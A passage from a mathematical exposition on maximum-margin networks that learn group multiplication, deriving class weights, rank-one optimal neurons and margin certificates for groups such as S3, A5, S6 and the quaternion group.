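The proof requires $p$ to be odd, but $p$ does not have to be prime. An even modulus $n$ has one extra frequency, $n/2$, whose weights alternate in sign. This frequency equals its own negative modulo $n$, so its squared norm is not divided between $j$ and $-j$, and under equal class weights its neurons have scores $\sqrt2$ times as high as any others. They would be the only optimal neurons, but they can detect only whether the sum is even or odd. A certificate therefore needs unequal class weights, chosen so that the other frequencies reach the same score. The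 same problem arises for most non-commutative groups, because their irreps have different dimensions.

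## The margin argument for groups with real representations

For many non-commutative groups whose irreps all have real matrices, Morwani and colleagues find unequal class weights that make the certificate work. Their theorem again concerns the quadratic network and the full multiplication table. It has two conditions, in which the sums run over all irreps except the trivial one:

1. The network has at least $2\sum_R d_R^3$ neurons.
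2. For every conjugacy class $C$ other than the identity, $\sum_R d_R^{1.5}\,\chi_R(C)<0$.

Under these conditions, the largest possible normalized margin is

$$\gamma^*=\frac{2}{3\sqrt{3|G|}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum_R d_R^{2.5}}.$$

In every network that reaches the maximum margin, each neuron with nonzero weights is a single-representation neuron for some non-trivial irrep, and each non-trivial irrep has at least one such neuron. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) presents this as the counterpart of the result for modular addition, with irreps in place of frequencies.

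The sign and standard irreps of $S_3$ have dimensions 1 and 2, so the first condition requires $2(1+8)=18$ neurons. For the second condition, the sum is $1\cdot(-1)+2^{1.5}\cdot 0=-1$ for the swaps and $1\cdot 1+2^{1.5}\cdot(-1)\approx-1.83$ for the cycles. Both sums are negative, so the theorem applies. Since $\sum_R d_R^{2.5}=1+2^{2.5}\approx 6.66$, the maximum margin is about 0.0236.

The second condition looks arbitrary at first. It comes from the choice of weights for the wrong answers.

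### The value of a single neuron

As before, the distribution over inputs is uniform. Each wrong answer has the form $abg$ with $g\neq e$, and we give it a class weight $\tau_g$ that depends only on the conjugacy class of $g$. In $S_3$, $g$ is a swap for the three wrong answers whose parity differs from the right answer's, and a cycle for the two with the same parity. We write $t$ for the total weight on the three answers of opposite parity. The other two share $1-t$, so $t$ determines all the class weights.

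As in modular addition, the squared terms cancel on average between right and wrong answers, and only $2\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)v(b)w(abg)]$ remains.

Let $\alpha_R$, $\beta_R$ and $\gamma_R$ be the coefficient matrices of $u$, $v$ and $w$ for the irrep $R$. Because $R(abg)=R(a)R(b)R(g)$,

$$w(abg)=\sum_R\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{R,ij}\,\big[R(a)R(b)R(g)\big]_{ij}.$$

The matrix entries of the irreps are orthogonal to one another, so the average of $u(a)R(a)_{ik}$ over $a$ is $\alpha_{R,ik}/d_R$. Averaging over $a$ therefore puts $\alpha_R/d_R$ in the place of $R(a)$, and averaging over $b$ puts $\beta_R/d_R$ in the place of $R(b)$:

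$$\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\big[u(a)v(b)w(abg)\big]=\sum_R\frac{1}{d_R^2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\alpha_R\,\beta_R\,R(g)\,\gamma_R^{\top}\big).$$

A neuron gains nothing from an irrep unless all three weight vectors contain it, just as with frequencies.

All members of a conjugacy class have the same weight, so we can replace $R(g)$ by its average over the class. Conjugation only permutes the members of the class, so this average commutes with every matrix of the irrep. By Schur's lemma, it must be a multiple of the identity matrix, and comparing traces gives the multiple as $\chi_R(C)/d_R$. (This step fails for the $2\times2$ rotation matrices of a cyclic group, which all commute with one another without being multiples of the identity. It is one reason why modular addition needs its own proof.) The average class-weighted margin of one neuron is then

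$$2\sum_R s_R\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\alpha_R\beta_R\gamma_R^{\top})}{d_R^2},\qquad s_R=1-\sum_{C\neq\{e\}}|C|\,\tau_C\,\frac{\chi_R(C)}{d_R}.$$

The factor $s_R$ measures how well the irrep $R$ separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The ratio $\chi_R/d_R$ equals 1 at the right answer, and $s_R$ is the gap between 1 and the weighted average of this ratio over the wrong answers. The gap is zero for the trivial irrep. In $S_3$, it is $2t$ for the sign irrep and $(3-t)/2$ for the standard irrep.

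### Why optimal neurons have rank one

The squared length of a weight vector is $\|u\|^2=\sum_R\frac{|G|}{d_R}\|\alpha_R\|^2$, where $\|\alpha_R\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Take a neuron of norm 1 that lies entirely in one irrep, and drop the subscript $R$. Its three matrices satisfy $\|\alpha\|^2+\|\beta\|^2+\|\gamma\|^2=d/|G|$, and we want the largest possible trace. Three inequalities settle the matter:

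$$\operatorname{tr}(\alpha\beta\gamma^{\top})\;\le\;\|\alpha\beta\|\,\|\gamma\|\;\le\;\|\alpha\|\,\|\beta\|\,\|\gamma\|\;\le\;\Big(\frac{d}{3|G|}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The first is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with the matrices treated as long vectors. For the second, note that each entry of $\alpha\beta$ is the inner product of a row of $\alpha$ with a column of $\beta$, and apply Cauchy–Schwarz to every entry. The third is the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. The best value for a neuron in the irrep $R$ is therefore

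$$\frac{2}{(3|G|)^{3/2}}\cdot\frac{s_R}{\sqrt{d_R}}.$$

A neuron that spreads its squared norm over several irreps does worse, for the same reason as a neuron with several frequencies.

Morwani and colleagues note when these inequalities become equalities, but their theorem says only that each neuron belongs to one irrep. The equality cases determine the form of the neuron much more closely:

- Equality in the second inequality requires every nonzero row of $\alpha$ to be parallel to every nonzero column of $\beta$. All of them are then multiples of a single vector $q$, so $\alpha=pq^{\top}$ and $\beta=qr^{\top}$ for some vectors $p$ and $r$.
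- Equality in the first requires $\gamma$ to be a positive multiple of $\alpha\beta$, and hence of $pr^{\top}$.
- Equality in the third requires the three matrices to have the same norm, so we can choose $p$, $q$ and $r$ to have the same length and $\gamma$ to equal $pr^{\top}$.

Every optimal neuron is therefore a rank-one neuron of the form

$$u(a)=p^{\top}R(a)\,q,\qquad v(b)=q^{\top}R(b)\,r,\qquad w(c)=p^{\top}R(c)\,r.$$

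Each pair of weight vectors shares one of the three vectors. A neuron in an irrep of dimension $d$ could use $3d^2$ independent coefficients, but an optimal one depends only on three directions and an overall scale, which take $3d-2$ numbers to specify. For the six-dimensional irrep of $S_5$, that is 16 numbers instead of 108.

For the standard irrep of $S_3$, the vectors $p$, $q$ and $r$ lie in a plane, at angles $\varphi_p$, $\varphi_q$ and $\varphi_r$. The elements $e$, $(123)$ and $(132)$ act as rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. On these three elements, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are cosines with phases $\varphi_q-\varphi_p$, $\varphi_r-\varphi_q$ and $\varphi_r-\varphi_p$. The first two phases add up to the third, so the phase rule of modular addition also holds on the cyclic subgroup. On the three swaps, each weight vector follows a second cosine of the same amplitude.

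The simplest case is $p=q=r=(1,0)$, up to scale. All three weight vectors are then proportional to the (1,1) entry of the matrices, which is constant on the left and right cosets of $\{e,(12)\}$. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) points out that, in general, $R(g)q$ is constant on each coset of the subgroup that fixes $q$, so the rank-one form is directly linked to cosets.

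The margin depends on the rank of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Although the optimal logits are sums of characters, a neuron does poorly if each of its weight vectors is the character. In that case $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all multiples of the identity matrix. The trace of the identity is $d$ and the product of the three norms is $d^{3/2}$, so the neuron reaches only $1/\sqrt d$ of the best value. This is 71% for the standard irrep of $S_3$ and 41% for the six-dimensional irrep of $S_5$. Spreading a neuron over $d$ dimensions inside one irrep reduces the margin by the same factor as spreading it over $d$ equally good frequencies in modular addition.

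He et al. derive the same rank-one form for all finite groups from the training dynamics. In the limit of their gradient flow, each coefficient matrix is a positive multiple of a product of the other two (with a transpose where needed). In the real case, these relations are the equality conditions above. Their proof also shows that some matrices of higher rank are equilibria of the flow, but these are saddle points, where a small disturbance grows in at least one direction, and training from a random start avoids them with probability one. The rank-one form therefore does not depend on the assumption that training finds the global optimum.

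### Equal weights favour the sign irrep

The best value of a neuron depends on the irrep through $s_R/\sqrt{d_R}$. The class weights affect $s_R$. Equal weights for all wrong answers are the obvious first choice to try, since they worked for modular addition with an odd modulus.

The character of a non-trivial irrep sums to zero over the group and equals $d_R$ at the identity, so it sums to $-d_R$ over the other elements. With equal weights, this gives $s_R=|G|/(|G|-1)$ for every non-trivial irrep. The value then depends on the irrep only through the factor $1/\sqrt{d_R}$, so it is largest for one-dimensional irreps. The sign representation is the only non-trivial one-dimensional irrep of a symmetric group.

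Neurons that use only one-dimensional irreps cannot solve the task for any non-commutative group. A one-dimensional irrep represents each group element as a number, and numbers commute, so the irrep takes the same value on $ab$ and $ba$. A network made only of such neurons therefore gives $ab$ and $ba$ the same logit, even when they are different elements. Equal weights still yield a valid upper bound on the margin, but no network attains it.

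The table shows the best value of each kind of neuron in $S_3$ for three choices of $t$, the total weight on the three answers of opposite parity.

| $t$ | Best sign neuron | Best standard neuron | Upper bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (equal weights) | 0.0314 | 0.0222 | 0.0314 |
| 0.451 | 0.0236 | 0.0236 | 0.0236 |
| 0.3 | 0.0157 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |

With equal weights, the bound is a third too high. Moving too much weight to the answers of the same parity makes only standard neurons optimal, and the standard character alone gives a margin of at most 0.0185.

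The equally weighted objective also matters in training. He and colleagues start their networks with very small logits, where the cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus the gap between the correct logit and the mean of all logits. That gap is a positive multiple of the class-weighted margin with equal weights. Early training therefore moves each neuron toward higher values of an objective that is maximized by a non-trivial one-dimensional irrep, if the group has one.

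Neurons nevertheless do not all end up at the irrep of lowest dimension. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) analyses a related energy function for quadratic activations and finds that its global maximum is at that irrep, but that every irrep gives a local maximum, where a neuron can stop. In the experiments of He and colleagues, more neurons settle on higher-dimensional irreps. He and colleagues attribute this to the random starting weights. An irrep of dimension $d$ accounts for $d^2$ of the $|G|$ coordinates of a weight vector, so large irreps begin with more of the norm. The preference for low dimension is thus an obstacle for the certificate, but it is of little use for predicting where individual neurons settle.

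### Weights that make the irreps tie

The certificate needs optimal neurons from every irrep that the network will use, so the class weights must make $s_R/\sqrt{d_R}$ equal across irreps. In $S_3$ this takes one equation. Lowering $t$ reduces the value of sign neurons and raises that of standard neurons. They tie when

$$2t=\frac{3-t}{2\sqrt2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{3}{1+4\sqrt2}\approx0.451.$$

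Each answer of opposite parity then has a weight of about 15%, and each wrong answer of the same parity about 27.5%. The tie also gives the lowest upper bound of any choice of $t$, because the bound is the larger of the two values and one falls as the other rises.

For a general group, Morwani and colleagues solve the equations with characters. Define a function $T$ on the group by $T(e)=1$ and $T(g)=-\tau_g$ for every other element. Then

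$$s_R=\frac{1}{d_R}\sum_{g\in G}T(g)\,\chi_R(g).$$

$T$ is constant on conjugacy classes, and every such function is a combination of characters, so $T=\sum_R z_R\chi_R$ for some coefficients $z_R$. Distinct characters are orthogonal and each has squared length $|G|$, which gives $s_R=|G|\,z_R/d_R$. For $s_R/\sqrt{d_R}$ to be the same for all non-trivial irreps, $z_R$ must be proportional to $d_R^{1.5}$. The trivial character has coefficient zero because the weights add up to 1, so that $T$ sums to zero. The requirement $T(e)=1$ fixes the remaining constant, and the result is

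$$\tau_g=-\,\frac{\sum_R d_R^{1.5}\,\chi_R(g)}{\sum_R d_R^{2.5}}.$$

(The published lemma omits the minus sign.)

The theorem's second condition is needed because a class weight cannot be negative. The condition modifies an identity that holds in every finite group, $\sum_R d_R\,\chi_R(C)=-1$ for every class $C$ other than the identity, by raising $d_R$ to the power 1.5. If the exponent were 1, the condition would always hold and the formula would give equal weights. The extra factor $\sqrt{d_R}$ compensates for the disadvantage of large irreps, but it also magnifies their characters, which can be positive on some classes. The sums are still negative for $S_3$, $S_4$ and $S_5$, but not for every group with real representations.

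With these weights, $s_R/\sqrt{d_R}=|G|/\sum_R d_R^{2.5}$ for every non-trivial irrep. Multiplying by $2/(3|G|)^{3/2}$ gives the margin in the theorem, though so far we have shown only that this value is an upper bound.

### A network that reaches the bound

To complete the certificate, some mixture of optimal neurons must have the same margin on every input and give all wrong answers the same logit. The identity for characters suggests how to do it. Let the network's logits be

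$$f(a,b)_c=\sum_R d_R\,\chi_R(abc^{-1}),$$

again without the trivial irrep. The right answer scores $\sum_R d_R^2=|G|-1$, and every wrong answer scores $-1$. In $S_3$, the right answer gets 1 from the sign irrep and 4 from the standard irrep. A wrong answer of opposite parity gets $-1$ and 0, and a wrong answer of the same parity gets 1 and $-2$. The totals are 5, $-1$ and $-1$.

It remains to produce each character from optimal neurons. The matrices preserve lengths, so $R(c^{-1})$ is the transpose of $R(c)$, and writing out the trace gives

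$$\chi_R(abc^{-1})=\sum_{i,j,k}R(a)_{ij}\,R(b)_{jk}\,R(c)_{ik}.$$

A pair of neurons can compute each of the $d_R^3$ products. In the first neuron, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are equal multiples of the three matrix entries, and in the second, $v$ and $w$ have the opposite sign. Both neurons have the rank-one form, with $p$, $q$ and $r$ equal to the $i$-th, $j$-th and $k$-th coordinate vectors in the first and $-r$ replacing $r$ in the second, so all $2d_R^3$ neurons are optimal. Within each pair the squared terms cancel. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the same need in its analysis of training, where several neurons together have to cancel the part of each neuron's output that is extraneous to the task.

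One coefficient in the published construction needs correcting. A single matrix entry has squared length $|G|/d_R$ across the group, so a neuron with the same coefficient on three such entries has norm 1 when the coefficient is $\sqrt{d_R/(3|G|)}$. The printed proof has $1/\sqrt{3|G|}$, which gives a norm of $1/\sqrt{d_R}$. For the standard irrep of $S_3$, the correct coefficient is $1/3$ and the printed one is about 0.236.

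The error does not affect the theorem. With the printed coefficients, the neurons of all irreps produce their characters at the same strength. The proof then multiplies the weights by $d_R^{1/3}$, up to a common constant, which correctly multiplies each character by $d_R$. If the neurons start with norm 1 instead, the corresponding factor is $d_R^{-1/6}$, and the final network is the same.

For $S_3$, the network with logits 5 and $-1$ has the following parts:

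| | Sign | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 | 16 |
| Cubed norm of each neuron | 19.1 | 13.5 |
| Cubed norm of all its neurons | 38.2 | 216 |
| Share of the total | 15% | 85% |

The total cubed norm is about 254.2 and the margin is 6, so the normalized margin is $6/254.2\approx0.0236$. This equals the upper bound, so the network is optimal. It is the 18-neuron network for $S_3$ from the first section, with all logits doubled.

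Fewer than eighteen neurons are enough. The two vectors $r$ and $-r$ serve only to cancel the squared terms, and other arrangements do this with fewer neurons. Let $p$ and $q$ range over the coordinate vectors as before, and $r$ over the $d+1$ corners of a regular simplex centred at the origin, which for $d=2$ is an equilateral triangle. The corners sum to zero, which removes the terms $u(a)^2w(c)$. For a fixed $r$, summing $v(b)^2$ over $q$ gives a constant, so the terms $v(b)^2w(c)$ vanish as well. The cross terms still sum to a multiple of the character because the corners are spread evenly over all directions. An irrep then needs $d^2(d+1)$ neurons instead of $2d^3$, which reduces the total from 18 to 14 for $S_3$ and from 1,190 to 714 for $S_5$.

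The vectors are also not unique, because any orthonormal basis can replace the coordinate vectors, with a separate choice of basis for each of $p$, $q$ and $r$. Two maximum-margin networks for the same group can therefore have no neurons in common, even though all their neurons have the rank-one form.

### How much of the norm each irrep carries

The theorem says that every non-trivial irrep must occur, and the same argument fixes how much weight each one has. Because the sums in the second condition are strictly negative, every wrong answer has a positive class weight. In any maximum-margin network, all wrong answers to a given input must then tie, so the logits have the same form as in modular addition:

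$$f(a,b)_c=F(a,b)+\gamma^*\,\mathbf 1[c=ab].$$

Multiply both sides by $\chi_R(abc^{-1})$ and sum over all $a$, $b$ and $c$. The term $F$ disappears because the character sums to zero over $c$, and the indicator leaves $\gamma^*|G|^2d_R$. On the side of the neurons, the squared terms disappear, and so does every neuron that belongs to a different irrep. An optimal neuron of norm $n$ in the irrep $R$ contributes

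$$2\Big(\frac{|G|}{d_R}\Big)^{3}\operatorname{tr}(\alpha\beta\gamma^{\top})=2n^3\Big(\frac{|G|}{3d_R}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

These contributions must add up to a positive number, so each irrep has at least one neuron. Solving for the cubed norms and inserting the value of $\gamma^*$ gives

$$\sum_{\text{neurons in }R}n^3=\frac{d_R^{2.5}}{\sum_{R'}d_{R'}^{2.5}}$$

for a network of norm 1. Every maximum-margin network for $S_3$ therefore has about 15% of its cubed norm in sign neurons and 85% in standard neurons, whatever its width.

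Morwani and colleagues state only that each irrep is present. They also remark that higher-dimensional irreps have more neurons in their construction, but the optimum does not determine the number of neurons, because splitting a neuron into several smaller copies can leave the logits and the $L_{2,3}$ norm unchanged. Sign neurons make up 11% of the 18-neuron network and 14% of the 14-neuron network, but their share of the cubed norm is the same in both. A test of the theorem on a trained network should therefore compare cubed norms.

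Here are the predictions for the three smallest non-commutative symmetric groups, with the memorizing network for comparison:

| Group | Width in the theorem | Maximum margin | Margin of memorization | Shares of cubed norm, by dimension of the irrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_3$ | 18 | 0.0236 | 0.0107 | 1: 15%; 2: 85% |
| $S_4$ | 126 | 0.00208 | 0.00067 | 1: 2.6%; 2: 15%; 3: 41% for each of two |
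| $S_5$ | 1,190 | 0.000133 | 0.000027 | 1: 0.4%; 4: 12% for each of two; 5: 21% for each of two; 6: 33% |

The advantage over memorization grows from a factor of 2.2 for $S_3$ to about 5 for $S_5$.

The theorem requires an optimal network for $S_5$ to use the sign irrep, but this irrep's share is so small that a trained network could lack it and still come within about 1% of the maximum normalized margin. If all the sign neurons are removed from the optimal network, the right answer scores 118, wrong answers of opposite parity score 0, and wrong answers of the same parity score $-2$. The margin falls from 120 to 118, but the cubed norm falls too, so the normalized margin is still 98.7% of the maximum. In $S_3$, the same removal leaves only 78%.

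## Groups for which the margin argument predicts only some representations

A group fails the theorem's character condition if the sum $\sum_R d_R^{1.5}\chi_R(C)$ is positive for some non-identity class $C$. The wrong answers in that class then get a negative weight, so the class-weighted margin can fall below the true margin and no longer gives an upper bound. The balanced network with logits $\sum_R d_R\,\chi_R(abc^{-1})$ still exists and still has the normalized margin given by the theorem's formula, but another network may now have a larger one.

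### Checking the condition

For symmetric groups, only the even permutations need checking. Multiplying an irrep by the sign irrep gives an irrep of the same dimension, with the opposite character on odd permutations. On a class of odd permutations, the terms for these two irreps therefore cancel, and an irrep unchanged by the multiplication has character zero. Only the sign irrep's term remains, because the sum omits the trivial irrep that would cancel it, so the sum is exactly $-1$ on every odd class.

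In $S_5$, the sum is about $-6.03$ for double transpositions such as $(12)(34)$ and $-5.36$ for 3-cycles. For 5-cycles it is

$$1-2\cdot4^{1.5}+6^{1.5}\approx-0.30,$$

so $S_5$ passes, but narrowly. The 24 five-cycles make up 20% of the wrong answers and get only 2.7% of the class weight.

$S_6$ has 720 elements and eleven irreps: two of dimension 1, four of dimension 5, two each of dimensions 9 and 10, and one of dimension 16. It fails the condition on two conjugacy classes. For 5-cycles the sum is $1-2\cdot 9^{1.5}+16^{1.5}=11$, and for a 4-cycle combined with a separate swap, such as $(1234)(56)$, it is $1-4\cdot5^{1.5}+2\cdot9^{1.5}\approx10.3$.

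A smaller failure is the alternating group $A_5$, the 60 even permutations of five objects. All its irreps are real, and the non-trivial ones have dimensions 3, 3, 4 and 5. The 5-cycles split into two conjugacy classes, which only the two three-dimensional irreps (3 and 3′ in the table) can tell apart:

| Class of $A_5$ | Size | $\chi_3$ | $\chi_{3'}$ | $\chi_4$ | $\chi_5$ | Sum in the condition |
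|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12)(34)$ | 15 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +0.79 |
| $(123)$ | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −3.18 |
| $(12345)$ | 12 | 1.618 | −0.618 | −1 | 0 | −2.80 |
| $(13524)$ | 12 | −0.618 | 1.618 | −1 | 0 | −2.80 |

The formula for the class weights would give the double transpositions a total weight of about −10%.

### Selecting irreps and classes

For groups that fail, Morwani and colleagues propose building the certificate from part of the character table. One chooses a set of non-trivial irreps and an equally large set of non-identity conjugacy classes, and then solves two systems of linear equations. The first finds class weights, zero outside the chosen classes, for which all the chosen irreps have the same value $s_R/\sqrt{d_R}$. The second finds coefficients $\lambda_R$ for which the logits $\sum_R\lambda_R\,\chi_R(abc^{-1})$ are equal on all the chosen classes. The choice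 yields a certificate if it passes three checks:

- No class weight and no coefficient $\lambda_R$ is negative.
- No irrep outside the chosen set has a larger value of $s_R/\sqrt{d_R}$.
- No wrong answer outside the chosen classes has a higher logit.

The class weights must add up to 1 over all wrong answers, so each class counts as many times as it has elements, but the published equation counts each class only once. The published inequalities also allow ties, but an irrep outside the chosen set is certain to be absent from every maximum-margin network only if its value is strictly lower.

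Morwani and colleagues do not show that a suitable choice always exists. It does, because the two systems describe a small two-player game. One player picks an irrep $R$, the other picks a class $C$ of wrong answers, and the first player receives

$$A(R,C)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_R}}\Big(1-\frac{\chi_R(C)}{d_R}\Big).$$

If the first player mixes the irreps in proportions $p_R$, a network that divides its cubed norm among optimal neurons for the irreps in these proportions can separate the right answer from the wrong answers in $C$ by $\frac{2}{(3|G|)^{3/2}}\sum_R p_R A(R,C)$. If the second player mixes the classes in proportions $q_C$, the best value of a neuron in $R$ under those class weights is $\frac{2}{(3|G|)^{3/2}}\sum_C q_C A(R,C)$.

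Unlike the original problem, this game has a payoff that is linear in each player's mixture, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The best margin the first player can guarantee therefore equals the lowest bound the second player can impose. Every finite group with real irreps has a certificate. With enough neurons, the group's maximum margin is the value of the game times $2/(3|G|)^{3/2}$. A standard result on such games also gives a solution with equally many irreps and classes, as the proposal requires.

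### The alternating group $A_5$

For $A_5$, one choice that works is the irreps of dimensions 3, 3 and 4, together with the 3-cycles and both classes of 5-cycles. This choice leaves out the five-dimensional irrep and the double transpositions.

The two three-dimensional irreps tie only if the two classes of 5-cycles have the same total weight, which we call $t$. The 3-cycles then have weight $1-2t$. From the characters, $s_3=1-t/3$ and $s_4=3/4+t$, so all three irreps tie when

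$$\frac{1-t/3}{\sqrt3}=\frac{3/4+t}{2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t\approx0.292.$$

The 3-cycles have the remaining weight, about 0.416. The value of $s_R/\sqrt{d_R}$ is 0.521 for the three- and four-dimensional irreps but only 0.484 for the five-dimensional irrep, so no maximum-margin network for $A_5$ contains a neuron in the five-dimensional irrep.

The second system gives the two three-dimensional irreps equal coefficients, twice that of the four-dimensional irrep. The logits are then $2\chi_3+2\chi_{3'}+\chi_4$:

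| Answer | Optimal network | Balanced network |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 16 | 59 |
| differs by a 3-cycle | 1 | −1 |
| differs by a 5-cycle | 1 | −1 |
| differs by a double transposition | −4 | −1 |
| **Margin** | 15 | 60 |
| **Cubed $L_{2,3}$ norm** | 34,757 | 143,785 |
| **Normalized margin** | $4.32\times10^{-4}$ | $4.17\times10^{-4}$ |

The norms follow from the previous section's result that, with optimal neurons, logits of $\lambda\chi_R$ require a cubed norm of $\lambda(3d_R|G|)^{3/2}/2$. The class weights give an upper bound of $2\cdot0.521/180^{3/2}\approx4.32\times10^{-4}$, which equals the first network's margin, so that network is optimal.

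The balanced network has 47% of its cubed norm in the five-dimensional irrep. Part of the effect is to raise the logits of the double transpositions to match those of the other wrong answers, which does not increase the margin.

As before, the ties determine the weight of each irrep. In every maximum-margin network for $A_5$, each three-dimensional irrep has 36% of the cubed norm and the four-dimensional irrep has 28%. On average, the logits of the double transpositions are lower than those of the other wrong answers by a third of the margin.

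The prediction that the five-dimensional irrep of $A_5$ should be missing is definite, but it depends on a difference in margin of only 3.4%. A trained network that contains this irrep violates the prediction, yet its margin may still be very close to the maximum. $A_5$ is therefore a poor test of whether margins matter at all, although it is a demanding test of whether training reaches the exact optimum.

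### The symmetric group $S_6$

In $S_6$ the difference is larger. Solving the game gives logits equal to the sum of the two ten-dimensional characters plus three times the sum of the four five-dimensional ones. The right answer has a logit of 80. A wrong answer has a logit of 8 if it differs from the right one by a double transposition, a 3-cycle or a pair of 3-cycles, 0 if it differs by a 5-cycle or an odd permutation, and −12 otherwise.

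The matching class weights put 84% on the double transpositions and 16% on the two classes of 3-cycles. Under these weights, $s_R/\sqrt{d_R}$ is 0.365 for all six irreps in the network, 0.302 for the nine-dimensional irreps, 0.255 for the sixteen-dimensional one and zero for the sign irrep. The maximum margin is therefore about $7.27\times10^{-6}$, 20% more than the balanced network's $6.06\times10^{-6}$. The irreps absent from the optimum account for 64% of the balanced network's cubed norm.

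The character condition would not have been a good guide to this solution. It fails on only two classes, but the optimum gives no weight to those two or to the classes of odd permutations, which all satisfy the condition. A negative weight in the formula shows only that the full set of irreps and classes does not work.

The optimum is also less constrained than for $A_5$. An irrep and its product with the sign irrep have the same character on even permutations, so the class weights do not distinguish between them. The five-dimensional irreps together must have 68% of the cubed norm and the ten-dimensional ones 32%, but the split within each such pair is partly free. Some optimal networks contain only three of the six irreps, two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 10. A trained $S_6$ network that lacks one of the six can still be consistent with the margin account, but a network with substantial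 weight in the sixteen-dimensional irrep is not at the maximum.

### Irreps that are not real

Cyclic groups show that the formula for real irreps does not carry over to other groups unchanged. For the $p-1$ non-trivial irreps of $C_p$, all of dimension 1, it gives

$$\frac{2}{3\sqrt{3p}}\cdot\frac{1}{p-1}=\sqrt{\frac{4}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)},$$

which is $\sqrt2$ times the true maximum, because a neuron with real weights must divide its squared norm equally between the frequencies $k$ and $-k$.

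Irreps come in three types. *Real* irreps have real matrices in suitable coordinates. *Complex* irreps have characters with some non-real values, and they come in conjugate pairs, like the frequencies $k$ and $-k$. *Quaternionic* irreps have real characters, but no choice of coordinates makes all their matrices real. The average of $\chi_R(g^2)$ over the group is 1 for real irreps, 0 for complex ones and −1 for quaternionic ones.

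Beyond modular addition, the margin theorems of Morwani and colleagues do not cover complex or quaternionic irreps, and the later work on arbitrary finite groups concerns training dynamics. For a squared loss, two inputs and one-hot encoding, *Sequential Group Composition* gives the best value of a single neuron as proportional to $1/\sqrt{c_R d_R}$, where the missing factor $c_R$ is 1 for real irreps and 2 for the others. The bound by He and colleagues on the energy that drives training has the same factor for conjugate pairs. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* optimizes over only one irrep from each conjugate pair, since that irrep's component determines the other's when the weights are real.

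With this factor, the certificate extends to all finite groups. The class weights must now make $s_R/\sqrt{c_R d_R}$ equal across irreps. Repeating the calculation of the previous section gives the condition

$$\sum_R\sqrt{c_R}\,d_R^{1.5}\,\chi_R(C)<0\quad\text{for every }C\neq\{e\}$$

and, if it holds, the maximum margin

$$\gamma^*=\frac{2}{3\sqrt{3|G|}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum_R\sqrt{c_R}\,d_R^{2.5}},$$

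where both sums run over all non-trivial complex irreps, including both members of each conjugate pair.

Relabelling gives a network that reaches this value. Replacing $a$, $b$ and $c$ by $xay^{-1}$, $ybz^{-1}$ and $xcz^{-1}$ leaves the task unchanged, because the product of the first two is $xabz^{-1}$. The same relabelling turns an optimal neuron into another optimal neuron. If a network contains all the relabelled copies of a neuron, their cross terms add up to a multiple of the real part of $\chi_R(abc^{-1})$, and giving each copy a partner with weights $u,-v,-w$ cancels the squared terms. This network completes the certificate, though it may be far wider than necessary.

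For $C_p$ with $p$ an odd prime, the formula now agrees with the theorem for modular addition. It also covers $C_n$ for even $n$, where the frequency $n/2$ is a real irrep and the other $n-2$ non-trivial irreps are complex. The condition holds in this case, and the last denominator becomes $1+\sqrt2\,(n-2)$. If a group fails the condition, the answer comes from solving the game as before, with $c_Rd_R$ under the square root and the real part of the character in the payoff.

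Two groups of order 8 show that the type of an irrep matters even when its character does not change. The symmetries of a square and the quaternion group $\{\pm1,\pm i,\pm j,\pm k\}$ have identical character tables, with four irreps of dimension 1 and one of dimension 2. The two-dimensional irrep is real for the square and quaternionic for the quaternion group. The maximum margins are

$$\frac{2}{3\sqrt{24}}\cdot\frac{1}{3+2^{2.5}}\approx0.0157\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2}{3\sqrt{24}}\cdot\frac{1}{3+\sqrt2\cdot2^{2.5}}\approx0.0124.$$

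The character table alone therefore does not determine how large a margin a network can reach.

Quaternionic irreps are also an exception to the rank-one form. He et al. state their rank-one result for every finite group, but it cannot hold for the quaternion group. In the two-dimensional irrep, the coefficient matrix of a real weight vector is a real combination of the matrices for $1$, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Every nonzero combination of these matrices is invertible, so it has rank two. Neurons can settle in this irrep because a small component in another irrep uses an amount of norm that is second order in its size, but adds to the energy only at third order. The part of the theorem about single irreps is unaffected.

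*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* reports preliminary evidence from trained networks that is consistent with this account. It rewrites complex and quaternionic irreps as real irreps of twice the dimension and finds that the coefficient matrices have approximate rank two for complex irreps, four for quaternionic irreps, and one for irreps that were already real. We would expect these ranks if the matrices have rank one over the complex numbers or the quaternions, since a complex number has two real coordinates and a quaternion has four.

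## The view that networks multiply representation matrices

The margin theorem describes the weights of an optimal network. Morwani and colleagues offer it as an explanation for why Chughtai and colleagues had found neurons in trained networks whose weights lie in a single irrep. Chughtai and colleagues had also proposed an algorithm in which the network uses such weights to turn $a$ and $b$ into matrices and multiply them. Morwani and colleagues restate both claims but prove only the one about weights, so the algorithm needs separate evidence.

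### The algorithm

For an irrep $R$, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $R(a)$ and $R(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $R(a)R(b)=R(ab)$.
3. Give each candidate $c$ the logit $\operatorname{tr}\big(R(ab)R(c^{-1})\big)=\chi_R(abc^{-1})$.

Take $a=(12)$ and $b=(23)$ in $S_3$, with the standard irrep. Both matrices are reflections of the triangle, and their product is

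$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

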